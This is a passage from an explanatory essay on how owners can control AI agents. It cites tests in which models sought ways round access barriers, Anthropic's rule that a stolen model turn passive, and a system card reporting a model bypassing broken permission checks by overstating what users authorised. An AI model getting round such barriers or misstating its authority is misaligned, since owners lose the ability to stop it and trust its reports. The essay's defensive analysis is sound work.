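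Their agent was hypothetical, but current agents sometimes push past restrictions to finish a job. When OpenAI tested how its models respond to a barrier, such as a message denying access, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tests were mostly low, and the models were trying to complete a task rather than avoid shutdown. Still, an owner who relies on an agent to obey a written "stop" should want a rate much closer to zero.

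*Corrigibility* deals with getting an agent to accept correction from its makers, but leaves open how the agent would know that an order really comes from them. Anthropic's published constitution, which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, addresses this. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its chain of command, for example by stealing the model, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything, escape or resist being shut down.

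The constitution thus treats orders to act differently from orders to stop. Someone who steals the model should get no work from it, while its rightful owner can always switch it off. If Claude wrongly concludes that it has been stolen, the owner loses its help for a while, which is usually much less harmful than having an agent that resists its owner. This approach is similar to letting remote advice make a robotaxi more cautious but not less.

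The weakness is that the model has to judge evidence that mostly reaches it as text, so an attacker may persuade it that a theft is authorised or that its real owner is an impostor. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect any defence that depends on a language model's judgment to remain fallible, and their objection applies equally to judgments about authority and to planted instructions. One security researcher told Fortune that users are delegating authority to a system without "strong isolation or a clear permission model".

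Anthropic's own tests give the critics some support. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Anthropic also found rare cases in internal use where Mythos 5.1 got round broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model was trying to finish the user's task, but it judged its own authority to be greater than it was.

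Letting the model refuse orders is still useful, because a signature or password shows whose account sent an order but not whether the order makes sense. Scharre valued soldiers partly because they might question an order to attack their own side. Similarly, a model that hesitates when a familiar account suddenly asks it to empty every wallet could catch a thief whose login passes every formal check. If the model is fooled, the limits on its tools still apply.

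Relying on the model's judgment alone to approve orders is dangerous. Ordinary software should check who is giving the order and what they may ask for. The model can then add protection by refusing suspicious orders that pass those checks, but it shouldn't be able to approve an order that the software has rejected or block a command to stop.

An agent is easier to stop than a drone in one respect, because it acts mostly through accounts on other systems, such as an email service or a bank, and its owner can close those accounts without the agent's cooperation. Binance did something similar after the theft, when it rebuilt systems and withdrew credentials connected with the affected engineers, according to Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*. An owner can also issue credentials that expire after an hour, which work like a drone's regular permission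 to continue. But a payment takes only a second, so a credential that can move money also needs a spending limit.
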